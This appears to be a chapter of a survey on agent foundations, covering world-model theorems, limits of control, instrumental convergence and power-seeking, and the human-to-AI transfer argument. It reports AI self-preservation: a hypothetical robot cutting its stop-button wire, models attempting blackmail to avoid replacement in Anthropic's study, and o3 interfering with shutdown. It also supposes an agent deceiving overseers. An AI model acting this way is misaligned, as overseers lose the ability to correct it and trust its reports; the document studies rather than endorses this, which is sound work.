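The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities never change, the agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions.

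A goal is a sequence of steps, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher on the next move. It can also be a choice between several sequences, any of which will do. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent is capable up to depth n, with failure rate δ, if for every goal of depth n or less

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it).

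The comparison with the best possible agent allows for bad luck. If even the best agent would achieve a goal only half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to achieve it at least 45 per cent of the time. The definition doesn't involve preferences, so the agent doesn't have to satisfy any of the axioms of expected utility. Richens and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that it never chooses at random.

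They prove that the choices of such an agent determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

When the failure rate δ is small and the goal depth n is large, the error shrinks roughly in line with δ/√n + 1/n. If an action works 70 per cent of the time and the agent's failure rate is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.15 at depth 21 and about 0.015 at depth 2,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one (δ = 0.9) must have a fairly accurate model if it maintains that rate on very deep goals. At depth 2,001, its error for the same action is at most about 0.046.

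These are absolute errors, and they can be large compared with the probability of a rare event. An agent that is perfect up to depth 21 need not distinguish an outcome that happens once in a thousand tries from one that happens once in a million. This matters for safety because many of the events people most want an AI system to foresee are rare.

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without any internal representation of it. Many developers have since trained agents without giving them an explicit model, partly because accurate models of the real world are hard to learn. If Richens and colleagues are right, leaving out the explicit model doesn't avoid this difficulty, because an agent that meets their conditions has learned a model anyway.

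### How to extract the model

The proof is a procedure for recovering the model from the agent's choices. Suppose the warehouse robot pushes parcels from a loading bay towards a conveyor belt, and each push has a 0.7 chance of landing the parcel on the belt. An experimenter who doesn't know this number gives the robot a goal with two options:

- switch on a green lamp, then push ten parcels and have at most k of them land on the belt;
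- switch on a red lamp, then push ten parcels and have more than k of them land on the belt.

The robot can't affect how a push turns out, so its only real decision is which lamp to switch on. The experimenter repeats the offer for different values of k.

| k | Chance that at most k land | Chance that more than k land | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Red |
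| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Green |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |

An ideal robot flips from red to green at k = 7. The experimenter divides 7 by 10 and gets an estimate of 0.7, without having seen a single push. The procedure works because the flip comes at the median number of successes, which is always within one of the average. Ten pushes correspond to a goal of depth 21, with one step for the lamp and two for each push. With more pushes, the experimenter can measure the probability more finely. (In the version for nearly perfect agents, Richens and colleagues subtract a half from k before dividing, which gives 0.65 here but makes almost no difference with a thousand pushes.)

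A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 still has to flip at 7, because flipping anywhere else would mean choosing an option that is too unlikely to succeed. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could flip at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate would be between 0.6 and 0.8. The experimenter recovers the whole model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and possible result. The proof only uses goals of this simple kind, so the robot doesn't need to be good at every goal of the same depth.

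The procedure fails with short-sighted agents. Suppose the robot only receives goals that its next move will settle. It can achieve them as often as possible by knowing which action is best for each goal, without knowing how likely that action is to work. If it pushes with its left arm, the experimenter learns that the left arm is at least as reliable as the right, but not whether both arms work nine times in ten or hardly ever. Richens and colleagues prove that no other procedure can do better, since the choices of a perfect short-sighted agent are compatible with any value of any single transition probability. Nayebi sees the same weakness in the good regulator theorem, because a constant response may be enough for immediate control but fails when several steps have to fit together.

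Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure, which asks agents to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. Their artificial environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and each action in each state had at most 5 possible results. They trained ten agents at each of eleven levels of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. For the least experienced agents, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 with goals of depth 10 and 0.155 with goals of depth 600. For the most experienced agents, it was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. For comparison, the results of an action had an average probability of at least 0.2.

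Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The procedure still worked well when an agent's average failure rate was low, which suggests that the theorem's condition is stricter than it needs to be. The agents in the experiment already had explicit models, which the researchers had built from the random steps. The procedure recovered much of what these models contained using only the agents' choices, but the experiment doesn't show that an agent trained without an explicit model would develop one.

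### Averages, random choices and hidden states

Many real agents choose partly at random, and hardly any can see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that only has to do half as well as the best could choose between two options by tossing a coin every time, and its choices would reveal nothing about any world model it had.

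Cifuentes also extends the theorem to environments where the agent can't see the true state. It holds even when every state looks the same, because the goals concern the true states and have no deadline. An agent can wander at random until it happens to have pushed ten parcels, and may never find out that it has achieved its goal. It needs knowledge only for its first choice, between the lamps. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned what the agent observes, an agent that sees nothing useful could be perfect without knowing how its world works. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false. Real tasks usually have deadlines, which limits how widely this extension applies.

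Nayebi takes a different route and assumes only that the agent does well on average over some collection of tasks. Each task comes down to a bet on what will happen after a given sequence of actions. Let p be the probability that the event happens, m the distance between p and one half, and w the probability that the agent makes the worse bet. The agent's regret, which is the share of the best possible success rate that it loses, is

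regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

Suppose the robot bets on whether a door will open when it pushes, and the true chance is 0.9. If it makes the worse bet a quarter of the time, it wins 70 per cent of its bets instead of 90, so its regret is about 0.22. An agent with low average regret can therefore rarely make the worse bet, except when the odds are nearly even. In a fully observed environment whose states can all be reached, an observer can use such an agent's bets to recover approximate transition probabilities, even if the agent randomises.

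When the true state is hidden, a simple bet reveals much less. The robot should bet that the door will open whether the chance is 0.6 or 0.9, so its choice doesn't show which chance it assigns. Nayebi therefore offers the robot a choice between the bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning. If it prefers the bet to a 0.8 lottery but not to a 0.95 lottery, it is treating the chance that the door will open as between those numbers. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error is at most 0.05.

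Nayebi also shows that low regret requires memory. Suppose the robot sees the same closed door on two occasions. On one, it has just watched the supervisor unlock the door, which now has a 0.9 chance of opening. On the other, it has watched her lock the door, and the chance is 0.1. If the robot's memory is in the same state both times, it must bet the same way both times, and its average regret is about 0.44 however it bets. A robot with low regret on such pairs must therefore remember what the supervisor did.

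The remaining features follow from the same argument with different tasks. If the tasks fall into separate groups, an agent that does well must preserve the distinctions that each group requires. Nayebi calls this informational modularity, though the agent need not have a separate part for each group. If hidden conditions can reverse which bet is right, the agent must keep track of them. Nayebi compares this to the way moods such as fear or alertness affect everything an animal does. Two agents that do well on the same tasks, and remember nothing that the tasks don't require, must have memories that are the same except for how their states are labelled. This result is relevant to whether two minds share the same concepts.

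These theorems don't establish anything about consciousness, although Nayebi's blog post about them has the subtitle "Why AI Consciousness May Be an Inevitable Byproduct of Capability". Nayebi argues that capability leads to world models, memory and the other features, and that those features may then lead to subjective experience. He has proved only the first step and describes the second as a major open question, though he finds it plausible. One of his reasons is that a good world model must include a model of the agent itself, because the agent has to predict what its own actions will do. This doesn't follow from the theorem about transition probabilities, because the recovered model describes how the world responds to each action and can be perfectly accurate without containing anything about why the agent acts as it does.

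### How much information control requires

A world model is a lot to demand of an agent. One can prove something with weaker assumptions by asking only how much information the agent must have. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare a controller that observes a system before acting with one that acts blindly. Let ΔH be the amount by which a controller reduces the entropy of the system. Then

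ΔH(sighted) ≤ ΔH(blind, at best) + I(X; C),

where I(X; C) is the mutual information between the state X of the system and the state C of the controller. Each bit of information that the controller gathers can improve on the best blind control by at most one bit.

Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip the switch. A blind controller removes no entropy, since the lamp remains equally likely to be on or off whatever the controller does. A controller that sees the lamp can always turn it off, which removes one bit of entropy and uses one bit of information. If its sensor is right only 90 per cent of the time, it gathers about 0.53 bits of information and removes the same amount of entropy, so it reaches the limit.

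Suppose the controller also has a button that turns the lamp off whatever its state. A blind controller can press the button and remove the whole bit of entropy, so success is no longer evidence that the controller has information about the lamp. The same is true of the device that keeps the vents shut. Touchette and Lloyd's bound handles such cases correctly because it subtracts the entropy reduction a blind controller could achieve. *Proof Explained* therefore treats the bound as a selection theorem, meaning that anyone who selects a policy that does better than every blind policy has selected one that carries information about its environment.

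*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* suggests that mutual information is probably necessary for a world model but not sufficient. That seems right, because the controller in the example only knows whether a lamp is on. The bound covers only one round of observing and acting, and it measures predictability rather than success at a goal. *Goal directed optimisation requires information* extends the idea to agents that steer towards particular outcomes.

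According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), the best policy for an agent that collects reward over many steps contains n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m available actions in each state. Any particular policy is best in only a small share of possible environments, so learning which policy is best reveals something about the environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, the formula gives about 46 bits, far too few to specify the 2,000 transition probabilities of an environment that size. The agents studied by Richens and colleagues must know much more because they have to succeed at many different goals, whereas an agent that maximises a single reward can ignore whatever doesn't affect that reward.

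### Whether real agents meet the conditions

The information that Richens and colleagues recover fits the loose definition of a world model, since one can use it to work out the likely effects of actions. But they recover it from the agent's policy, and a lookup table could have the same policy. The experimenter would extract the same 0.7 from a table of the robot's moves, although no entry in it would contain that number or stand for the conveyor belt. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem therefore doesn't solve the agent structure problem or show where to look for a model inside a neural network.

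Real agents also don't clearly meet the condition on failure. The best public software agents complete METR's longest tasks only about half the time, and they may fail completely at some tasks that other systems could do. A single complete failure can make the original theorem's guarantee worthless, although the experiment suggests the model often survives. Most people could choose sensibly between the lamps for ten parcels, but nobody comes close to the best possible performance on every goal with hundreds of steps. Nayebi's condition suits both humans and AI systems better, because an agent can satisfy it while failing badly at a few tasks. But its conclusions also hold only on average, and the average could hide a serious mistake about something the tasks rarely test.

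The original theorem doesn't cover environments where an agent can cause permanent damage, because it assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other. The robot can't unbreak a bottle, and it can't switch itself back on after someone presses its stop button, so the theorem doesn't apply to a warehouse with a working stop button. Nayebi's bets about hidden states don't need this assumption, because each one ends after a short sequence of actions.

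Good performance isn't evidence of knowledge that the tasks don't test, as with the robot that works only in daylight. A poor result isn't evidence of ignorance either, because the procedure can miss much of what an agent knows, for instance when the agent has an accurate model but plans badly.

### Uses in safety work

Several proposals for safe AI require an accurate model of the world, which people would use to check an agent's plans before it carries them out. A common objection is that AI systems may soon act competently in areas that humans can't model. Richens and colleagues answer that people could extract the model from the agent itself. This would require only watching its choices, so it would work even if a company kept its system's internals secret. The extracted model would also become more accurate as the agent got better at long tasks, where the danger may be greatest.

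The main practical obstacle is size. If a warehouse has 50 shelves that can each hold any number of parcels, 40 distinct parcels can be distributed among them in about 10⁶⁸ ways, too many to ask about one at a time. A model that covers only what matters for a task might be enough. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that agents which achieve goals stated in ordinary language must have partial models of this kind. In their tests on tabletop robotics tasks, partial models reduced the number of options to search and led to higher rewards than full models did.

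Richens and colleagues also conclude that if an agent can't learn how some part of the world works, nobody can guarantee that it will succeed at long tasks there, and that it will have to learn as it goes, no faster than the world responds. This gives only limited reassurance, because the theorem applies to agents that succeed at a wide range of goals, and an agent could cause a disaster by succeeding at just one.

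The procedure also requires knowing the agent's goal. Planning takes a model and a goal and produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a policy and a model and infers the goal. Richens and colleagues take a policy and a goal and infer the model. If the robot is honestly trying to choose the likelier option but believes that a push works nine times in ten, it will flip at 9 instead of 7, and the experimenter will correctly infer its mistaken belief. But a robot that knows the true figure and wants people to trust its pushes could also flip at 9. The experimenter could push some parcels and find that the figure is wrong, but that wouldn't show whether the robot was mistaken or deceptive. In areas where people can't run the test themselves, they might not notice the error.

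## Whether capable minds tend to seek resources and power

An agent that has a goal and knows how its world works can figure out what would help it reach that goal. The warehouse robot reasoned this way when it cut the wire of its stop button. A robot that sorted books or scrubbed floors for the same payoffs would have had the same reason to cut the wire. Many researchers therefore expect capable agents with very different final goals to pursue some of the same means, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

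### The claim and its exceptions

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI system with a harmless goal may still do harm unless people design it carefully. He described several "drives", by which he meant tendencies that any sufficiently advanced system will have unless someone deliberately counteracts them. Bostrom kept the idea but disliked the word. People don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, he pointed out, although doing so keeps them out of trouble that would get in the way of almost any other plan. His version is that certain means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five:

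- **Self-preservation:** an agent can usually do more for a future goal if it is still around.
- **Keeping its goals:** if its goals change, it will stop working towards the present ones.
- **Cognitive enhancement:** better reasoning and more information lead to better decisions.
- **Better technology:** the agent gets more of what it wants from the same materials.
- **Resources:** matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project.

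Bostrom allows exceptions to most of these instrumental goals. Software that can copy itself need not preserve any particular copy. An agent may change its own goals so that others will trust its promises. Intelligence takes resources to maintain, and a young sea squirt digests part of its own brain once it has attached itself permanently to a rock. Resources may not be worth pursuing if they are hard to get or if rivals already hold them. But if getting them takes no effort, an agent with even a modest goal can use any amount. For example, an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep building equipment to check that it has made 32.

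### Counting goals

Suppose that at the end of the day the robot can switch itself off for good, or stay on and then park permanently in either the east bay or the west bay. Its goal depends only on which of these three endings it reaches, and waiting carries no penalty. We don't know the goal, but we know that it gives the endings values of 10, 5 and 0 in one of six possible orders.

| Off | East bay | West bay | Best first move |
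|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Switch off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Switch off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases. The particular numbers don't matter. If we draw the three rewards independently from the same distribution, each ending is equally likely to be the best, and two of the three require the robot to stay on.

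The result does depend on the robot losing nothing by waiting. Suppose each reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the delay in reaching a bay halves the bay's value to the robot. Switching off is then best two times in three instead of one in three.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of counting into a general theory. They define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

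POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s) is the total reward an ideal agent could collect from s onwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number between 0 and 1. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent's choices can no longer affect that reward, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, the robot's power is 1/2 once it is off and 2/3 while it can still choose between the bays. A third bay would raise the 2/3 to 3/4.

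The main theorems start from any reward function and consider every version of it made by shuffling which states carry which rewards, as in the table, so they don't need to assume that rewards are drawn at random. Suppose that one action leaves the agent with a copy of all the options that another action would leave, and perhaps more, and that the agent can reach each set of options only through the corresponding action. Then at least as many versions make the first action best as make the second best. Turner and colleagues prove a related result for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Such agents tend not to end up in any one particular state that they would never leave, and being switched off is usually such a state. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, dying at once leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other endings possible,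 so most reward functions favour staying alive.

The theorems allow cases where the less powerful option is best for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one direction leads to a state with power 3/4 and the other to a state with power 2/3, yet the second direction is best two times in three because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals. They also note that their definition of power counts anything that some policy could achieve, including picking the winning lottery ticket. A version for limited agents counts only what the agent knows how to do. By that measure, an agent that acts blindly among five possible endings has power 1/2, one that knows how to reach three of them has 3/4, and one that can reach all five has 5/6.

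### Agents that are not ideal

No real agent always finds the best policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore replaces the assumption of ideal choice with a weaker condition. The paper covers any decision-making procedure with an adjustable setting, such as the rewards used in training. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if every setting that produces an outcome in the first set can be rearranged to produce one in the second. If each of those settings can be rearranged into n different settings that do so, and no two of them share a rearranged setting, then at least n times as many settings produce outcomes in the second set as in the first.

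The theorem can apply even to a simple procedure that doesn't maximise anything. Suppose the robot has a dial with six positions and switches itself off only in position 1. It then stays on in five times as many positions as it switches off in. The theorem doesn't apply to a robot that switches itself off wherever the dial points, because that robot is not retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli's main example is the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, explores so poorly that it never learns to leave the first room, whatever the rewards. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms. It trains an agent to stay in the first room if the key there is worth more than a sword elsewhere, and to leave for the sword if the two rewards are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because people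 want methods that can train agents for any task. If so, the tendency should become stronger as methods improve.

The tendency to survive also depends on what the setting controls. The player in this game has five possible first moves. If a procedure attaches a reward to each move and ignores what follows, at least four times as many settings lead it to choose another move as lead it to choose "down". If only "down" saves the player's life, most settings then get the player killed. The tendency to survive appears when the agent chooses based on where it will end up, as a useful agent usually must.

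### Goals that come from training

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that using these theorems to make forecasts about AI requires a further assumption. Their count gives equal weight to every version of a reward function produced by shuffling its rewards, but developers try to write good reward functions, and some versions are much likelier than others.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues this point using a man who can help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he was lucky not to become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more dangerous. Likewise, most rearrangements of a well-trained system's values may be alarming, but we can't infer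 from that how close training came to producing one.

Thorstad is right, and this is a serious gap in the argument. But the rewards used in training also tend to favour staying on, because people build robots to do things, and nearly everything they reward requires the robot to be running. The warehouse robot's original reward already favoured staying on, so the count is unnecessary for that robot. However, training may not make the robot care about that reward.

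Turner has come to doubt that it does. The 2022 paper already cites his argument that reward changes a network during training without necessarily producing a system that pursues reward. He later agreed with a critic who had called it misguided to think about optimal policies at all, and said that his failure to listen was a serious error that had made his work less useful. He still thinks the theorems have interesting implications for goals that an agent represents internally and uses for planning. Applying those implications to a real system would require showing that it has such goals, which so far can't be done from behaviour alone.

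### What counts as a separate outcome

Even if we set training aside, the count depends on how we divide up the possible endings. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the warehouse still has two bays, the best of the twelve endings is in Dreamland five times in six. The reasoning meant to show that most agents resist shutdown would then imply that most agents choose to enter Dreamland.

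If that conclusion is correct, there is an easy way to make AI safe. If it is wrong, the obvious explanation is that an agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. The argument could be repaired by counting only the differences that agents are likely to care about, but that requires knowing something about their goals.

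Another critic showed that the way we describe an environment can change which states count as more powerful. One can describe any environment so that each state includes a log of every action so far. If the same number of actions is available at every step, every state then leads to the same number of possible futures, and if we draw their rewards in the same way, all states have equal power. A switched-off robot takes no actions to log, so this objection seems weaker for shutdown than for subtler kinds of power, such as owning a second warehouse.

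### How weak the tendency might be

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* separates the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will try to get it. Bostrom's statement combines the two. Having a lot of money may help someone achieve their goals, but they may still not try to become a billionaire, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. A forecast about AI requires the second claim.

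Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random. Her desires assign a value to every complete way the world could go, including her own actions, and each value is independent of the others. If Sia controlled the warehouse robot, she might care as much about whether she had ever cut a wire as about whether she finished the shift. If her only two options were to cut the wire or leave it alone, she would be equally likely to prefer either. The robot in the table, by contrast, cared only about where it ended up.

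With three or more options, some small biases appear. Sia leans towards options that leave less to chance. If the values of the worlds all follow the same bell curve, the expected utility of an option varies in proportion to

√(Σ P(w)²), summed over all the worlds w that the option might lead to.

The standard deviation of an option's expected utility is 1 if its result is certain and about 0.71 if it is a coin toss between two results. Because the certain option's expected utility varies more, it is more often the highest and more often the lowest. In Gallow's example with three options, Sia has a 38 per cent chance of choosing the one that leaves least to chance, 33 per cent for the middle one and 29 per cent for the one that leaves most to chance.

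She also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can choose between two prizes if she keeps them, but will certainly take the first if she changes them. There are then three possible results, and two of them follow from keeping her desires. If we draw each result's value at random in the same way, keeping her desires is best two times in three. The calculation is the same as for the parking bays.

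Finally, Sia favours choices that lead to more choices. Gallow warns that this isn't the same as wanting to survive. Suppose she can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. More of her possible plans begin with roulette, so she is more likely to play. Gallow finds no general bias towards resources, technology or self-improvement, and calls the instrumental convergence thesis "mostly false".

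These biases are weak because random desires are odd. Almost every Sia cares about countless details for their own sake, so almost none has a simple goal that more resources would serve. An AI trained to make money or prove theorems probably isn't like that. Gallow sets aside the possibility that training makes the intended goal more likely, which the vote over shuffled rewards also leaves out, and ends by calling for more empirical work on which desires AI systems will have.

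*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that the argument doesn't need a distribution over goals. It treats people's ability to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal is, because an agent has to keep operating to achieve anything. But it concedes to Gallow that this shows only that the agent has an incentive to remove that ability, not that it will, since the size of the disadvantage is left open. The original robot shows why the size matters. If it lost 4 points for cutting the wire instead of 1, it would have the same incentive to get rid of the button but would leave the button alone.

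*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that this helps much with prediction, because we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. For example, whether a longer battery life or a stronger arm would make a robot more powerful depends on its work. The claim is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of getting near-absolute power. This makes sense because being able to do almost anything would help with nearly every goal, so we could rank that option first without knowing the goal.

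Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. If promoting a goal means making it more likely to be achieved, the account must specify which alternative it is being compared with. A spare battery makes a robot more likely to finish its shift than it would be without one, but spending an hour getting the battery may not make it more likely to finish than spending that hour on the work.

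### From power to power over people

In the theorems, an agent has more power when it is in a better position to achieve its goals, and Thorstad points out that those goals might be to save the whales or to help people. Power in this sense is milder than what motivates the research, which is the fear that AI will take control away from humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents who care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes power away from others.

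Thorstad also distinguishes pursuing something from pursuing it whatever the consequences. He would like to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. He fairly expects anyone who predicts catastrophe to show that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about people, that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity. Bostrom would answer that an agent can behave well merely as a means to its goal. An agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi may cooperate only as long as cooperation gets it more digits.

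As evidence that modern systems have broader values, Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. The refusal is good evidence that language models understand what people would object to, but much weaker evidence about what they do when they are in the middle of a task and someone is about to stop them.

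### What models do when someone is about to stop them

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, tested this by giving 16 models from several companies the job of handling email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model learned that it was about to be replaced and discovered a damaging secret about the executive responsible. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and several models from other companies did so in most runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to prevent the replacement, so these rates don't measure how often a model would do this in ordinary use. The models may also have suspected a test. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it tried blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those in which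 it concluded that it was being tested.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test in the same year. Models worked through easy maths problems, and partway through they learned that the computer would shut down before they could finish. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. In later experiments with more models, the rates varied greatly with the wording of the instructions.

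Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were simply confused about what people wanted. The models had been told to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, but not which mattered more. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda report that the resistance disappeared in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the OpenAI models they tried when they stated plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority.

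This is strong evidence against a desire to survive for its own sake, but weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, which doesn't require such a desire. A model that resists shutdown in order to finish its maths problems is doing what the warehouse robot did, even if it sincerely believes people want it to finish. The two explanations lead to different behaviour only when the instructions are clear. A confused assistant will then stop, whereas an agent with a strong goal of its own will look for a way to carry on. Palisade found that some models interfered despite explicit instructions not to, so confusion may not explain every case. But a model has little to lose when its task is a few maths problems, and these experiments tested models from 2025, which could manage only much shorter tasks than the best agents can now.

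### What a designer can use

If the general argument is sound, giving one of these models a different task won't help much, because the new task will also go unfinished if the model stops. Someone who studied only that model might miss this and blame its maths task. The designer has to change how stopping compares with finishing. The clearer instructions did this, and the proposal to give an agent no preference between finishing and stopping early has the same purpose.

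The argument also affects how far a designer should trust a good test result. Turner and Tadepalli think training agents by reward was safe in 2022 only because those agents couldn't learn the long series of actions needed to resist people. DQN stays in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge whatever the reward, so its behavior there doesn't show where a better explorer would go. Similarly, a robot may leave its wire alone for several hundred shifts either because it has no reason to cut it or because it hasn't discovered what the wire does. An experimenter who knows the robot's payoffs can work out which explanation to worry about, and should repeat the test whenever the robot learns something new about the building.

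## The argument from two humans to a human and an AI

The theorems on preferences, world models and power each describe a single agent. Keeping an AI system safe also involves its relationship with the people who instruct it, check its work and decide how far to trust it. People have long experience of such relationships with one another. The transfer argument is that a result about two humans should also apply to a human and an AI.

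The argument has a deductive form and an inductive form. Both can be illustrated with an old rule for sharing a cake, in which one person cuts and the other chooses. Suppose a woman and an AI system use this rule to share a fast computer between six in the evening and six in the morning. The AI values every hour equally, so it divides the night at midnight. The woman values each hour before midnight twice as much as each hour after it, so she takes the first part, which is worth two thirds of the total to her.

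The deductive form of the argument goes like this:

1. If two agents meet certain conditions, cutting and choosing lets each of them secure at least half by their own reckoning.
2. This woman and this AI system meet the conditions.
3. Therefore each of them can secure at least half.

The cut-and-choose proof requires that the cutter can make two parts it values equally, that the chooser can tell which part she values more, and that neither can seize both. It holds whether each of them is a human or an AI, so it doesn't rely on the example of two children sharing a cake. The example does show that real agents can meet the conditions and that the idealisations are tolerable. The proof assumes perfect judgement, but a chooser who misjudges each part's share by up to 5 percentage points still gets at least 45 per cent.

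Now suppose the AI divides a pile of research proposals that the woman barely understands. If she might be wrong by 40 points, she can count on only 10 per cent. The theorem still holds, but she no longer comes close to meeting its conditions.

The inductive form starts from an observation. Suppose people who cut a cake hardly ever run off with both halves, even when nobody could stop them. This doesn't follow from the theorem. If we expect the same of the AI, we are assuming that whatever restrains people, perhaps shame or the hope of being invited back, also restrains the AI. The inference is only as good as the similarity between humans and the AI in the respects that matter, and we often don't know which those are.

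Agent foundations has no standard statement of the transfer argument. Altair's view that agency is substrate-independent is a natural premise for the deductive form, since if a theorem assumes nothing about what agents are made of, an AI's material can't exclude it. The field's candidates for such a theorem include agreement theorems, which concern shared beliefs; results about natural latents, which concern shared concepts; and results about program equilibrium, which concern agents that can read each other's code.

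Explicit appeals to human cases come more often from economics. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) call on researchers to explain AI agents with "tools designed to study human agent behavior".

### Differences that could break the argument

At least six differences between humans and AI systems could make a result about two people fail for a person and an AI.

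| Difference | Theorems at risk | Observations at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in ability | Those that need each agent to judge, predict or check the other | Anything seen only between people of similar ability |
| Shared biology and upbringing | Those that need the same starting beliefs or concepts | Whatever rests on sympathy, shame or unspoken understanding |
| Copying and rerunning | Those that treat each side as one agent with one history | Whatever rests on reputation, or on nobody getting a second try |
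| Speed | Those in which the two sides take turns | Whatever rests on having time to notice and object |
| Legal and social penalties | Those that assume enforceable agreements | Honesty among people who risk fines, dismissal or disgrace |
| Values that come from training | Those that take each agent's goals as given in advance | Whatever people do for pay, rest or praise |

Differences in biology and upbringing are mostly a problem for the inductive form of the argument. A theorem still applies despite these differences unless one of its conditions depends on a shared biology or upbringing. A gap in ability and a lack of penalties are problems for both forms, because many theorems about two agents assume that each can check the other or hold the other to a deal.

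Some of the differences can help people. A developer who has kept a copy of a model can offer it the same temptation fifty times from the same starting point, which an employer can't do with an employee. The differences might also help the AI, since a system with a good model of its overseer could rehearse a request a thousand times before making it.

Differences among human pairs offer a partial test of the inductive form. Some pairs consist of an expert and a child, or of strangers with no common language or court. A result that holds for all of these pairs is more likely to transfer to a human and an AI than one that researchers have seen only among colleagues in the same office. But no human can be copied, so this test can't cover everything in the table.

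### Employers and employees

Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. The principal can't see everything the agent knows or does, and the two want different things. In an example from Rauba and colleagues, an employee works in a gold mine that yields either $2,000 or $500. Hard work raises the chance of the larger yield from one third to two thirds, but the employer can see only how much gold the mine yields, not how hard the employee works.

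If the wage is fixed, the employee has no reason to work hard, and the employer can expect $1,000 before wages. Suppose instead that the employer pays a bonus w only for the larger yield, and that hard work is as unpleasant for the employee as losing c dollars. If the employee cares only about average pay and effort, hard work is worthwhile when

(p_hard − p_easy) × w ≥ c,

where the two p's are the chances of the larger yield with and without hard work. A bonus of $100 raises expected pay by about $33, so it is enough if c is no more than that. The employer's expected profit then rises to about $1,433.

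This small theorem requires an agent that compares expected payoffs, wants the bonus and can adjust its effort, and an employer who pays it. Neither has to be human, but a language model doesn't normally earn a wage. Carlier and Davidson, in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, suggest that computing power could replace wages in principal-agent models, because AI systems need it to run. That would work only for a system that wanted computing power and acted to get it.

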